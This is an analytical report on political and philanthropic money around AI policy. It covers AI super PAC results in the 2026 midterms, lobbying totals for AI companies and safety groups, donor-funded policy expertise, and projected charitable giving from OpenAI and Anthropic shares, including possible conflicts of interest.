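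| Montana's 1st district | $0.6 million for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint conceded to Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina's 1st district | $0.5 million for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | – | Buckhout conceded to Don Davis (D) |

About 96% of the money Leading the Future spent in these races backed candidates who lost. Its worst result was in South Carolina, because it spent more on Graham than on any other candidate except Bores. Andrews attacked Graham over the money, using the nickname "Data Center Darline". The nickname suggests that the support somewhat hurt Graham, at least with voters who disliked data centres. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

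Public First did no better in Florida. It spent another $740,000 against Daniel Franzese, a Republican rival of Singer's, but Singer lost to a Democrat on whom Leading the Future had spent about $260,000. In Nebraska, its candidate, Ricketts, won, but Fairshake had spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, so Public First's spending is very unlikely to have decided the race.

The swing to the Democrats explains much of this. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that they won control of Congress. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, including candidates who favoured AI safeguards. Leading the Future had spent half of its money supporting Republicans, so it would have done badly even if no voter had thought about AI.

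The Tech Oversight Project collected more than 175 advertisements by AI super PACs, and researchers told Jenkins that most of them did not discuss or highlight AI. A network that wants an ally in Congress can praise the candidate on whatever local voters care about. Advertisements that never mention AI can change who writes the rules, but they are unlikely to make anyone more or less afraid of the technology, which limits what election money can explain about public opinion.

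### How the networks read the results

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. It had been just as confident after its largest defeat, Bores's loss. A week later, Carson said the project of countering opponents of regulation "is winning" and pointed to the donations that had followed. Those donations are evidence that the defeat angered donors, but they don't show that voters had changed their views. Public First's claim about November is better founded, since Leading the Future's most expensive candidate in the general election did lose, but Public First's Republican losses deserve the same weight.

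Leading the Future has described its goal differently. Its spokesman Jesse Hunt told Axios in July that its funds would help it keep "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that standard, a friendly member from a safe seat is worth as much as one from a marginal seat, because each has one vote on a federal AI law. The network's many safe winners could then be a gain, but only if its support affects how they vote, since members who already agreed with it would have voted the same way without its support.

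In October, before the results were in, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. OpenAI had an interest in distancing itself from its president's unpopular donations, but the results of the competitive races largely support Altman's remark. For the safe seats, a fairer test will be whether members supported by Leading the Future vote differently from similar members it did not support when Congress votes on overriding state AI laws.

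## Who spends more on lobbying, policy expertise and public persuasion?

AI companies spend several times as much as safety groups on federal lobbying. Safety donors have probably given more than companies have to outside research and training on AI policy, though companies employ many more policy specialists of their own. Which side spends more on public persuasion depends on whether Anthropic's $40 million in gifts to Public First Action is counted as safety or industry spending.

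### Federal lobbying

Organisations that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report every quarter how much they spent, what issues they raised and who did the lobbying. A company's report should include its payments to outside lobbying firms. Those firms also file their own reports, so adding the two together counts the same money twice.

| Organisation | 2025, $ million | April–June 2026, $ million |
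|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 6.0 |
| Amazon | 17.9 | – |
| Alphabet (Google) | 13.1–16.6 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 9.4–10.1 | 3.0 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 2.7 (January–September) | – |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 1.0–1.6 (estimate) | – |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 0.3 | – |
| Center for AI Policy | 0.3 (estimate) | – |
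| Encode | 0.2 (estimate) | – |

Most of the company figures for 2025 come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, by Issue One, a nonprofit that wants less money in politics, and from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which summarises a Bloomberg ranking. Their figures for Alphabet and Microsoft differ, perhaps because they include different subsidiaries. Anthropic's total is the sum of quarterly figures from Axios (2025) and Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The third-quarter figure for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz comes from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), which also gives $1.5 million for the chipmaker AMD in that quarter. Andreessen Horowitz also lobbies on cryptocurrency, so not all of its spending is on AI.

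Lobbying spending is growing fastest at the specialist AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* reports that OpenAI spent almost 18% more in the second quarter than in the first. Meta spends much more, but its spending is flat. It spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and $5.9 million in the third, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Its total for the first nine months was about $19 million, slightly less than in the same months of 2025.

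*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at a combined $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second. This implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' figures in Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have counted payments to outside firms twice. If it overstated both quarters by the same proportion, the three companies spent about $5.4 million in the third quarter.

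### Where the $105 million comes from

*AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reports that 11 "Big Tech" companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying of every kind. Safety advocates often say that the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025. The Counterfactual, a blog that wants safety donors to put billions into media and politics, gives this figure for the AI industry, but it probably comes from Moore's total for big technology companies.

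Moore does not list the 11 companies, but a plausible list gives nearly the same total. Issue One counted $71 million for eight companies, including Meta, ByteDance, Snap and X. Adding Amazon, Anthropic and Apple (roughly $10 million) brings the total to about $102 million. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) has a slightly higher total, presumably for a different set of companies. All these sums include lobbying about children's online safety, app stores, taxes and TikTok's ownership.

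The Counterfactual's figure for Nvidia, $4.97 million, is much closer to the filings. Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying reports, lists $3.46 million for what appear to be the first three quarters of 2025, and Quiver Quantitative lists $1.44 million for the fourth. These total $4.90 million, more than seven times the $640,000 that Nvidia spent in 2024. The remaining $70,000 may come from an outside firm's report.

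The blog links this spending to the Trump administration's decision to loosen controls on chip exports. Nvidia lobbied on those controls, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also met Trump several times that year. The filings assign no dollar value to those meetings, so $4.9 million is a poor measure of Nvidia's efforts to win the change.

### Why AI totals run high

A lobbying report lists many issues but gives only one sum for all of them. If a company pays a firm $100,000 for three months' work on taxes, trade and AI, a search of the reports for "AI" will return the whole $100,000, even if the firm worked on AI for only one afternoon.

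Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found almost $130 million of payments to outside firms for AI-related work in 2025. This is more than the $105 million, even though it excludes companies' own lobbying staff. Bloomberg Government searched across all industries for terms such as "robotics", "GPU" and "self-driving", and warns that some of the money may not have been for AI. Some of it also paid for lobbying against AI companies. For example, the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI developers to respect its members' copyrights, paid lobbyists more than $1 million.

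Counting lobbyists instead of dollars has the same weakness. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI issues in 2025. That count treats someone who raised AI once that year the same as someone who worked on nothing else. But in Public Citizen's ranking of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists, 91 were corporations or their trade groups, an imbalance too large for loose counting to explain.

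OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, whose main business is AI, spent about $11 million on lobbying in 2025. If a quarter of the other companies' lobbying was about AI, which is only a guess, the total would be around $35 million. Companies also pay advisers who don't register as lobbyists, so filings understate what they spend on influence in Washington. For example, the defence company TurbineOne told Bloomberg Government that it uses a lobbying firm for help with its AI message, and the firm does not have to disclose those fees.

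### What safety groups spend

Americans for Responsible Innovation has the largest lobbying operation of the four safety groups in the table. It reported $230,000 in one October 2024 filing (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). Legis1 puts its total from April 2024 to early January 2026 at $2.81 million, or $1.6 million a year. If that total counts the $980,000 paid to outside firms twice, the actual rate is about $1 million a year.

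The other groups spend little. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $310,000 in 2025, according to The Counterfactual. Legis1 reports that the Center for AI Policy, with a team of three, spent $74,165 in the second quarter of that year. Encode AI (2025) reported $50,000 and two lobbyists for the same quarter. Encode's filing has the same problem as Meta's because it combines several issues, covering a law against sexual deepfakes and military purchasing rules as well as Congress's attempt to override state AI laws.

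If the Center for AI Policy and Encode kept up that pace all year, the four groups spent $1.9–2.4 million in 2025. The three AI companies spent about five times as much, and the 11 technology companies about 50 times as much. The safety total leaves out some groups, including the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving's political arm, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Legis1 found two reports of $110,000 each from the fund for the second quarter of 2026, but neither lists an issue, so the money may have been for global health.

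Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic lobbies for AI safety standards, among other things, and it spent more in 2025 than the four safety groups combined. Counting Anthropic with those groups would bring their total to $5.0–5.5 million, against $7.9 million for OpenAI and Nvidia. Anthropic also lobbies for its own commercial interests, so it doesn't belong entirely with the safety groups, but the ratio depends heavily on which side it is counted.

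Tax law is one reason safety donors spend so little on lobbying. Private foundations may not earmark grants for it, and US charities can spend only a limited amount on it. Under these rules, foundations can still pay for research and for training future officials.

### Grants for policy expertise

Members of Congress have few staff who understand machine learning, so they rely on outsiders to explain it. Safety donors began paying for this expertise years before AI companies had large lobbying operations. In 2019, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security. Open Philanthropy gave the center about $47 million more in 2021.

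| Recipient | Funder | Year | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Open Philanthropy | 2019 | $55 million over five years |
| CSET | Open Philanthropy | 2021 | about $47 million |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Open Philanthropy | 2022 | nearly $3 million |
| RAND | Open Philanthropy | 2023 | more than $15 million |
| Think tanks and universities | Google | 2023 | $20 million |

The four safety grants total about $120 million, an average of $24 million a year from 2019 to 2023. That annual average is at least ten times what the four safety groups spent on lobbying in 2025.

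CSET would probably not exist without Open Philanthropy's grants. RAND, a research organisation founded to advise the US military, takes in more than $300 million a year, mostly from government. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants to RAND, for work on AI and biosecurity, could influence which subjects it studied, but RAND could easily have survived without them.

Much of this research covers subjects other than extinction. CSET, for example, is best known for studying China's AI industry and the supply chain for advanced chips. Its researchers argued for limits on exports of chipmaking equipment before the Biden administration imposed broad controls in October 2022, and some of them joined that administration. Officials also had their own military reasons for the controls, so CSET was not solely responsible. Still, this is probably the clearest case of donor-funded expertise contributing to a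 policy that a large AI company opposed. Such gains can easily be lost, as when Trump relaxed the controls on Nvidia's sales to China in 2025.

Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) suggests that the donor is expanding this work. Watney is hiring a team for US AI policy and wants to put "thoughtful people in the room to debate the tradeoffs". He came from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Coefficient Giving supported early on and that aims to speed up scientific and technological progress. Slowing AI down is therefore unlikely to be the donor's only goal.

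### Politico's investigation

The best-known criticism of these grants is Brendan Bordelon's October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It was mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which recruits people with technical knowledge, trains them in how government works and helps them find a temporary post. Horizon pays these fellows, so a congressional office gets an AI specialist for free.

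Bordelon found current and former Horizon fellows at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and on the staff of the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Others worked at RAND and CSET. An Open Philanthropy grant of nearly $3 million had paid for the first group of fellows. Critics told Bordelon that the network was drawing Congress's attention toward speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as bias, and that licensing rules for advanced AI would help the leading companies.

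Horizon said that it does not promote particular policies and that fellows work for the offices that host them. Open Philanthropy said it had no part in choosing the fellows or deciding where they worked.

These replies are a good answer to the charge that a donor was instructing congressional staff, but they are less convincing about who applies. People who apply for an AI policy fellowship from an organisation that AI risk donors support are probably more worried about AI than the average engineer, even if nobody asks for their opinions. Bordelon established who paid the fellows and where they worked, which is evidence of access, but to show influence he would have needed to compare the bills these offices wrote with what they would have written without a fellow.

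In December 2023 Politico reported more direct involvement at RAND, whose staff had helped draft President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models. RAND confirmed this and said that giving officials technical advice was its normal work. Any influence the donor had through RAND was short-lived, because Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

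### Industry-funded expertise

Companies also fund government fellowships. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association could give much the same defence as Horizon, since it chose the fellows itself. The concern that Horizon's fellows are compromised would apply equally to these fellows.

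Google's $20 million fund is the largest company programme for outside AI policy research in the table. Its first recipients included the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, neither of which speaks on Google's behalf. Companies also fund trade associations to represent them. TechNet spent $440,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and NetChoice spent $60,000, according to Issue One. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents business in general, had 91 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, more than any other organisation, according to Moore.

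Company spending on expertise can't be totaled because many think tanks disclose their donors only in broad bands or not at all, and a company's membership fee to a trade association pays for work on many subjects. Companies also have their own policy researchers and can send an engineer who built a model to explain it to a senator. Moore cites academics who told the Associated Press that AI lobbyists who present their work as education have an edge over impartial policy groups.

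Safety donors therefore lead in policy expertise only in a narrow sense. In the grants listed above, they gave outside institutions six times as much as Google did. Even that ratio could fall if companies published more of their donations. If expertise includes everyone companies pay to explain AI to officials, the industry is almost certainly ahead. But many officials find a CSET researcher more credible than a Google employee, so a dollar given to CSET may have more influence than a dollar spent on Google's staff.

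### Advertising and campaigns

Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, began a $10 million advertising campaign in November 2025 to promote AI's economic benefits and a single national law in place of state rules. The campaign is plainly accelerationist, but its budget is modest for national advertising. The Counterfactual notes that 30 seconds of Super Bowl airtime costs about the same.

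The Future of Life Institute responded in early 2026 with a campaign for stricter rules, reportedly worth up to $8 million. It could afford much more, because in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency that the institute valued at about $665 million.

ControlAI, a London campaign group, works mainly by meeting legislators. Its staff brief them on the danger of superintelligent AI and ask them to publicly support binding rules. Its website also helps voters write to their representatives. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had signed up in support. This is a real result for a small group, although legislators who agree to meet may already be sympathetic. ControlAI also sponsors online videos but does not appear to publish what it spends on them.

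Without Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action, the two sides are close, with the industry slightly ahead in announced advertising. The $40 million, none of which can be spent on elections, matters much more than that gap. If Public First Action spent even half of it on persuading the public, it spent twice as much as Build American AI put into its opening campaign. The comparison leaves out product advertisements. A commercial showing a chatbot helping with homework may make viewers more comfortable with AI without mentioning regulation, and companies spend far more on such commercials than either side spends on policy.

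### Did the campaigns change opinion?

Neither side appears to have published a controlled test of its advertising. Research on other political advertising suggests the effects would be small. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements, most of them from the 2016 US presidential campaign, in 59 experiments. On average, an advertisement changed viewers' rating of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. People know less about AI policy than about presidential candidates, so they may be easier to persuade about it.

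The evidence about news coverage is better. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic risk made readers more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Messages like those of the safety groups can therefore have some effect, at least briefly. The result also counts against the criticism that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems.

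The timing of changes in public opinion suggests that advertising did not have a large effect. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. The jump came after the release of ChatGPT and before either of the large advertising campaigns. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, may have contributed through free news coverage.

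Safety groups have also had expensive failures. *The AI Doc*, a documentary that The Counterfactual calls the field's biggest media project, earned $713,480 at the US box office from about 64,000 tickets. By spring 2026 safety donors had committed around $1 billion in total, but in a Yale poll from that season, cited by the same blog, 24% of voters rated AI as an important issue, compared with 84% for the cost of living.

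### Grants to journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the main safety-funded programme in journalism, trains reporters and pays for them to work in established newsrooms. Its supporters include Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. Critics see a parallel with Horizon. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* links to a story about a donor-funded media fellowship "shaping coverage of their pet issue".

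Tarbell also publishes Transformer, the news site whose campaign finance tracker supplied several of the election figures above. That connection is a reason to check Transformer's reporting against other sources. But the site has also criticized the pro-safety super PACs for their secrecy, which suggests that it doesn't simply side with its funders.

AI companies have announced larger sums for journalism. In 2023, OpenAI promised the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, $5 million in cash and up to $5 million in credits for OpenAI software. In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft promised up to $10 million, half of it in credits, for newsrooms to hire AI specialists and try AI tools. These grants are mostly for teaching journalists to use AI, whereas Tarbell pays them to report on it, so Tarbell's money probably has more effect on what readers learn about AI risk.

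Commercial deals are much larger than any of these grants. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, a reported $250 million or more over five years to use its articles. The deal gives News Corp a reason to want OpenAI to prosper, but it does not buy favourable coverage, and the Journal has continued to publish unflattering stories about OpenAI's finances.

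## Are the two sides' donors really separate?

The donors overlap a great deal. Several of the largest safety donors helped fund OpenAI or Anthropic in their early years, and shares in those two companies may soon fund much of AI safety. OpenAI stock already helps fund both sides. Greg Brockman, who owns a large stake in the company, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future. The OpenAI Foundation, whose assets are almost entirely OpenAI stock, is preparing more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience.

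### How safety donors helped start the labs

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but it received only about $137 million in donations in its first four years, roughly a third of it from Elon Musk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. In 2015 Musk also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which later criticized OpenAI. OpenAI's nonprofit status helped it recruit. It offered jobs to ten leading researchers at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. Many of the researchers it attracted feared that AI could threaten human existence.

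In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. If all of it arrived within those first four years, it made up more than a fifth of the donations. Open Philanthropy said on its grant page that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, not from the money itself. It also disclosed there that Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, lived with Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The Amodeis later left OpenAI to found Anthropic with five colleagues, and Karnofsky went to work there in 2025.

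Anthropic raised its first $124 million in May 2021. According to the company's announcement, Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit since renamed Macroscopic Ventures. Funders linked to these four investors (Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences) supplied $426 million of the $505 million that donors committed to AI safety in 2025, or 84%. Most of that money did not come from Anthropic shares, since Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and Schmidt at Google.

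Anthropic's second round, in 2022, raised $580 million, most of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then one of the biggest donors to effective altruism. FTX collapsed that November, and Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. The bankruptcy managers sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay FTX's customers and other creditors, so the proceeds did not go to philanthropy.

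These early investments in Anthropic were capabilities spending, because they helped build a lab that trains highly capable models. Safety-minded investors hoped that a cautious company working with the strongest models could study their dangers and set an example for its rivals. Others who worry about AI risk think Anthropic mainly sped up the race. Either way, safety donors and AI labs were not clearly separate in this early period.

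### Fortunes made of lab shares

The OpenAI Foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it held $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Together, these were worth more than 1,200 times what donors gave OpenAI in its first four years.

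Anthropic's shares will reach charity in three ways. Its seven founders, who together own about 1.69 billion shares, have pledged 80% of their personal holdings (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The title's figure of nearly $80 billion uses the last private share price. At the $83 price of the November share sale, the pledge was worth $112 billion. The company's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders could change their minds without breaking a contract.

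Employees have pledged shares too. Anthropic matches pledges three-for-one for longer-serving employees and one-for-one for newer staff, and about half of the staff take part. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in roughly $53 billion of matching shares. With a workforce of 5,300, this averages nearly $9 million per participant before the match, or somewhat less if former employees are included. *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) is about the cost of the match, which all of Anthropic's shareholders bear.

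The third route is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company that Anthropic owns. Anthropic has given the fund 846.8 million Anthropic shares, and the board may add another 2% of Anthropic each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would put the first addition at about $124.50 a share.

Giving shares away doesn't necessarily weaken the founders' control. Under the governance plan in its prospectus, Anthropic gave the founders a special share that has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. A founder can give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still help decide how to cast that vote. The founders' power is limited because trustees with no financial interest in the company choose a majority of the board.

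### Ransohoff's estimate, updated

Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, worked out in May how much charitable money the two companies might create. Her calculation has five steps:

1. OpenAI was worth $850 billion and the OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of it, which gives about $220 billion.
2. Anthropic was worth $900 billion. She assumed that the founders owned 13% and would give away 80% of that, which gives about $90 billion.
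3. An earlier source had put Anthropic employees' charitable accounts at $20–40 billion when the company was worth $350 billion. Since it had grown so much, she used $60 billion.
4. The total is $370 billion. If the donors spent 10% a year, they would give away $37 billion annually.
5. If both companies doubled in value and the donors spent 15% a year, the figure would be closer to $100 billion.

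Ransohoff called this "napkin math" and said actual spending could be much lower. TNW points out that Berger's figure of $40 billion a year is essentially her estimate restated by its largest expected beneficiary, so neither figure is independent evidence for the other.

Share counts from Anthropic's listing can replace two of her guesses. The 846.8 million shares in the Public Benefit Fund were 5% of the company in June, counting options and other rights to shares, so there were about 16.9 billion in all. The founders therefore owned 10%, not 13%, but the share price has more than made up for the smaller stake. Anthropic's shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November, which values the company at nearly $1.6 trillion. By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, or roughly $120, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*.

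| Source of money, $ billion | Ransohoff, May 2026 | Anthropic at $87.64 (23 November) | Anthropic at $120 (4 December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Anthropic's founders | 90 | 118 | 162 |
| Anthropic's employees, with the match | 60 | 70 | 96 |
| **Total of her three sources** | **370** | **408** | **478** |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | – | 74 | 102 |
| **Total with the fund** | **370** | **482** | **580** |
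| Spending at 10% a year | 37 | 48 | 58 |

The update keeps her value for OpenAI, which is still private. Using the $167 billion from the foundation's tax filing would lower every total by $53 billion, but that figure dates from the end of 2025. Her high scenario, which doubles the values and assumes 15% is spent each year, would now come to about $145 billion a year and require Anthropic to be worth more than $3 trillion.

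Two weeks of trading moved the total by almost $100 billion, far more than safety donors have ever given. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the assets at a similar $400 billion and calls a 10% spending rate reasonable, but warns that both figures depend on the value of two volatile companies.

### How much could reach AI safety?

Very little of this money can move before spring 2027, because insiders usually can't sell their shares during a lock-up period after a listing. Canelakes reports that the lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most Anthropic holders and up to 365 for the founders, though the founders may be able to sell some shares after about 180 days. The first full year without these limits will be 2028.

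Many employees will use donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that let donors take the tax deduction when they pay in and recommend grants later. Ransohoff notes that these accounts pay out an average of 20–25% of their assets a year, and treats this as a reason to think 10% is cautious. But the law sets no minimum payout, so an employee who has no time to choose charities can leave the money there for years.

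The 10% assumption looks much too high for the OpenAI Foundation. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reported in March that the foundation was promising $1 billion in grants over the next year. It then approved that much in eight months, a rate of $1.5 billion a year. This is less than 1% of its assets, and spending 10% would mean about $22 billion a year. Private foundations in the United States generally have to pay out about 5%, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so that rule doesn't apply. The foundation is new and has only begun to hire, so its spending rate will probably rise.

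Most of what the donors do spend will go to other causes. The OpenAI Foundation lists AI resilience as one of its three initial priorities, the first of which is curing diseases. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes $50 million in grants to 163 local nonprofits for social services, the arts and journalism. Anthropic has promised $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship placing young workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Associated Press found global health and animal welfare groups preparing for donations from Anthropic's staff.

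The share that will go to AI safety is mostly guesswork, but two existing funders suggest a range. Coefficient Giving, which has favoured the cause for a decade, is devoting about half of its 2026 grants to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation has approved $1 billion, of which $130 million (13%) is for resilience, and part of that $130 million is for pandemics and cybersecurity. The table below applies low and high assumptions to 2028, with Anthropic's shares valued at $87.64 each.

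| Source of money | Assets, $ billion | Paid out in the year | Share for AI safety | AI safety, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 220 | 1–5% | 5–13% | 0.1–1.4 |
| Anthropic's founders | 118 | 0–5% | 10–30% | 0–1.8 |
| Anthropic's employees, with the match | 70 | 5–20% | 10–30% | 0.4–4.2 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 74 | no timetable | unknown | 0 |
| **Total** | **482** | | | **0.5–7.4** |

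So between 1% and 15% of the headline $48 billion a year might reach AI safety. The low end, $0.48 billion, would be a modest addition to the $1.37–1.79 billion that donors will probably commit in 2026, while the high end, $7.2 billion, would be at least four times those commitments. Anthropic's employees make the most difference, because they may give soonest and many joined the company out of concern about AI risk.

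*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), a scenario model posted on a forum for effective altruists, gives a result near the top of this range. In its base case, $6.84 billion a year becomes available for strictly defined AI safety work in 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion of it. Unspent money builds up to about $20 billion by 2032, and the field cannot use the full annual sum until 2033. The idea that good projects will be scarcer than money is sensible, and Coefficient Giving already reports this problem. But the model's figures for the next few years look too low. It has $0.41 billion becoming available in 2027, less than half of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. The strict definition, under which 2025 spending was only $0.22 billion, explains part of the difference.

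If the existing donors keep giving at their 2026 rate, the new money would make up between a fifth and four-fifths of AI safety philanthropy in 2028. In the high case, most people studying whether OpenAI and Anthropic are dangerous would rely on funding that depends on those companies' share prices.

### Do the donors have a conflict of interest?

Critics say that donors with a stake in the labs will favour rules that suit the labs. A law requiring outside audits of every advanced model would cost Anthropic a tiny part of its revenue but might be a serious burden for a start-up. A long ban on training more capable models would hurt Anthropic's share price. A donor protecting an investment would therefore fund campaigns for audits but not for a ban, and could sincerely believe that audits were the wiser policy.

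With Anthropic's shares at $87.64, a 1% rise in the price adds about $1.9 billion to what its founders and employees have pledged, which is more than the highest estimate of all safety philanthropy in 2026. Pledging the shares to charity doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since someone who plans to spend the proceeds on malaria nets also wants the price to go up. According to the Associated Press, a spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna told the New York Times that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. If the nonprofit still holds the shares, the same conflict remains, because it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

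Defenders reply that it is better for donors to fund scrutiny of the source of their own wealth than for nobody to fund it. Berger told Smith that with AI companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", and that philanthropy can build expertise before governments are ready to act. He also said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money, so Berger has an obvious reason to stress its independence, though he may still be right.

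Both accounts predict that donors with lab shares will fund AI safety, so the existence of the grants can't decide between them. Other evidence could:

- **Timing.** Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk in 2015, six years before Anthropic raised any money. An investment in Anthropic therefore can't explain why Moskovitz and Tuna took up the cause, though it could affect which policies they support now.
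- **Positions that would cost the donor money.** Tallinn was already an Anthropic investor when he signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter for a six-month pause. This is good evidence about Tallinn, but he is only one donor.
- **Donors without a stake.** The cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute had nothing to do with a lab. If groups with similar views on the danger supported a ban less often when their donors owned lab shares, the critics would have a strong case. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.
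- **Treatment of critics.** A funder that cut grants to groups after they attacked Anthropic would confirm the suspicion. Checking this would require records of rejected applications and ended grants, which funders rarely publish.
- **Sales of shares.** If a donor sold its lab shares and went on funding the same kinds of policy work, the shares were probably not driving its choices.

The first two points are enough to reject the crudest accusation, that the donors invented a concern about AI to protect their investments. But they don't show whether those investments affect which rules the donors prefer. The donors' past behaviour is also a limited guide, because their investments were small for most of that period and will be enormous by 2028.

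### Counting Anthropic's political gifts both ways

Anthropic's $40 million donation to Public First Action, which the group may not spend on elections, could count as safety money because it pays for advocacy of AI safeguards, or as industry money because it comes from an AI company. It is therefore a good test of how much the sorting of donors matters. The table gives the industry's total first and the safety side's second.

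| Comparison, $ million | Gifts counted as safety money | Gifts left out | Gifts counted as industry money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money the two political networks say they have raised | 140 to 100 | 140 to 60 | 180 to 60 |
| Announced campaigns to persuade the public | 10 to 48 | 10 to 8 | 50 to 8 |
| Spending on congressional races | 37.6 to 26.4 | 37.6 to 26.4 | 37.6 to 26.4 |

The first row compares Leading the Future's announced $140 million with Public First's $80 million plus Anthropic's second gift. The industry's lead is 1.4 to 1 if Anthropic's gifts count as safety money and 3 to 1 if they count as industry money. In the second row, safety groups outspend the industry almost five to one in the first column, but the industry outspends them more than six to one in the last. The real change is smaller, because some of the $40 million is for policy work rather than advertising. The third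 row stays the same only if Public First Action has kept to Anthropic's condition.

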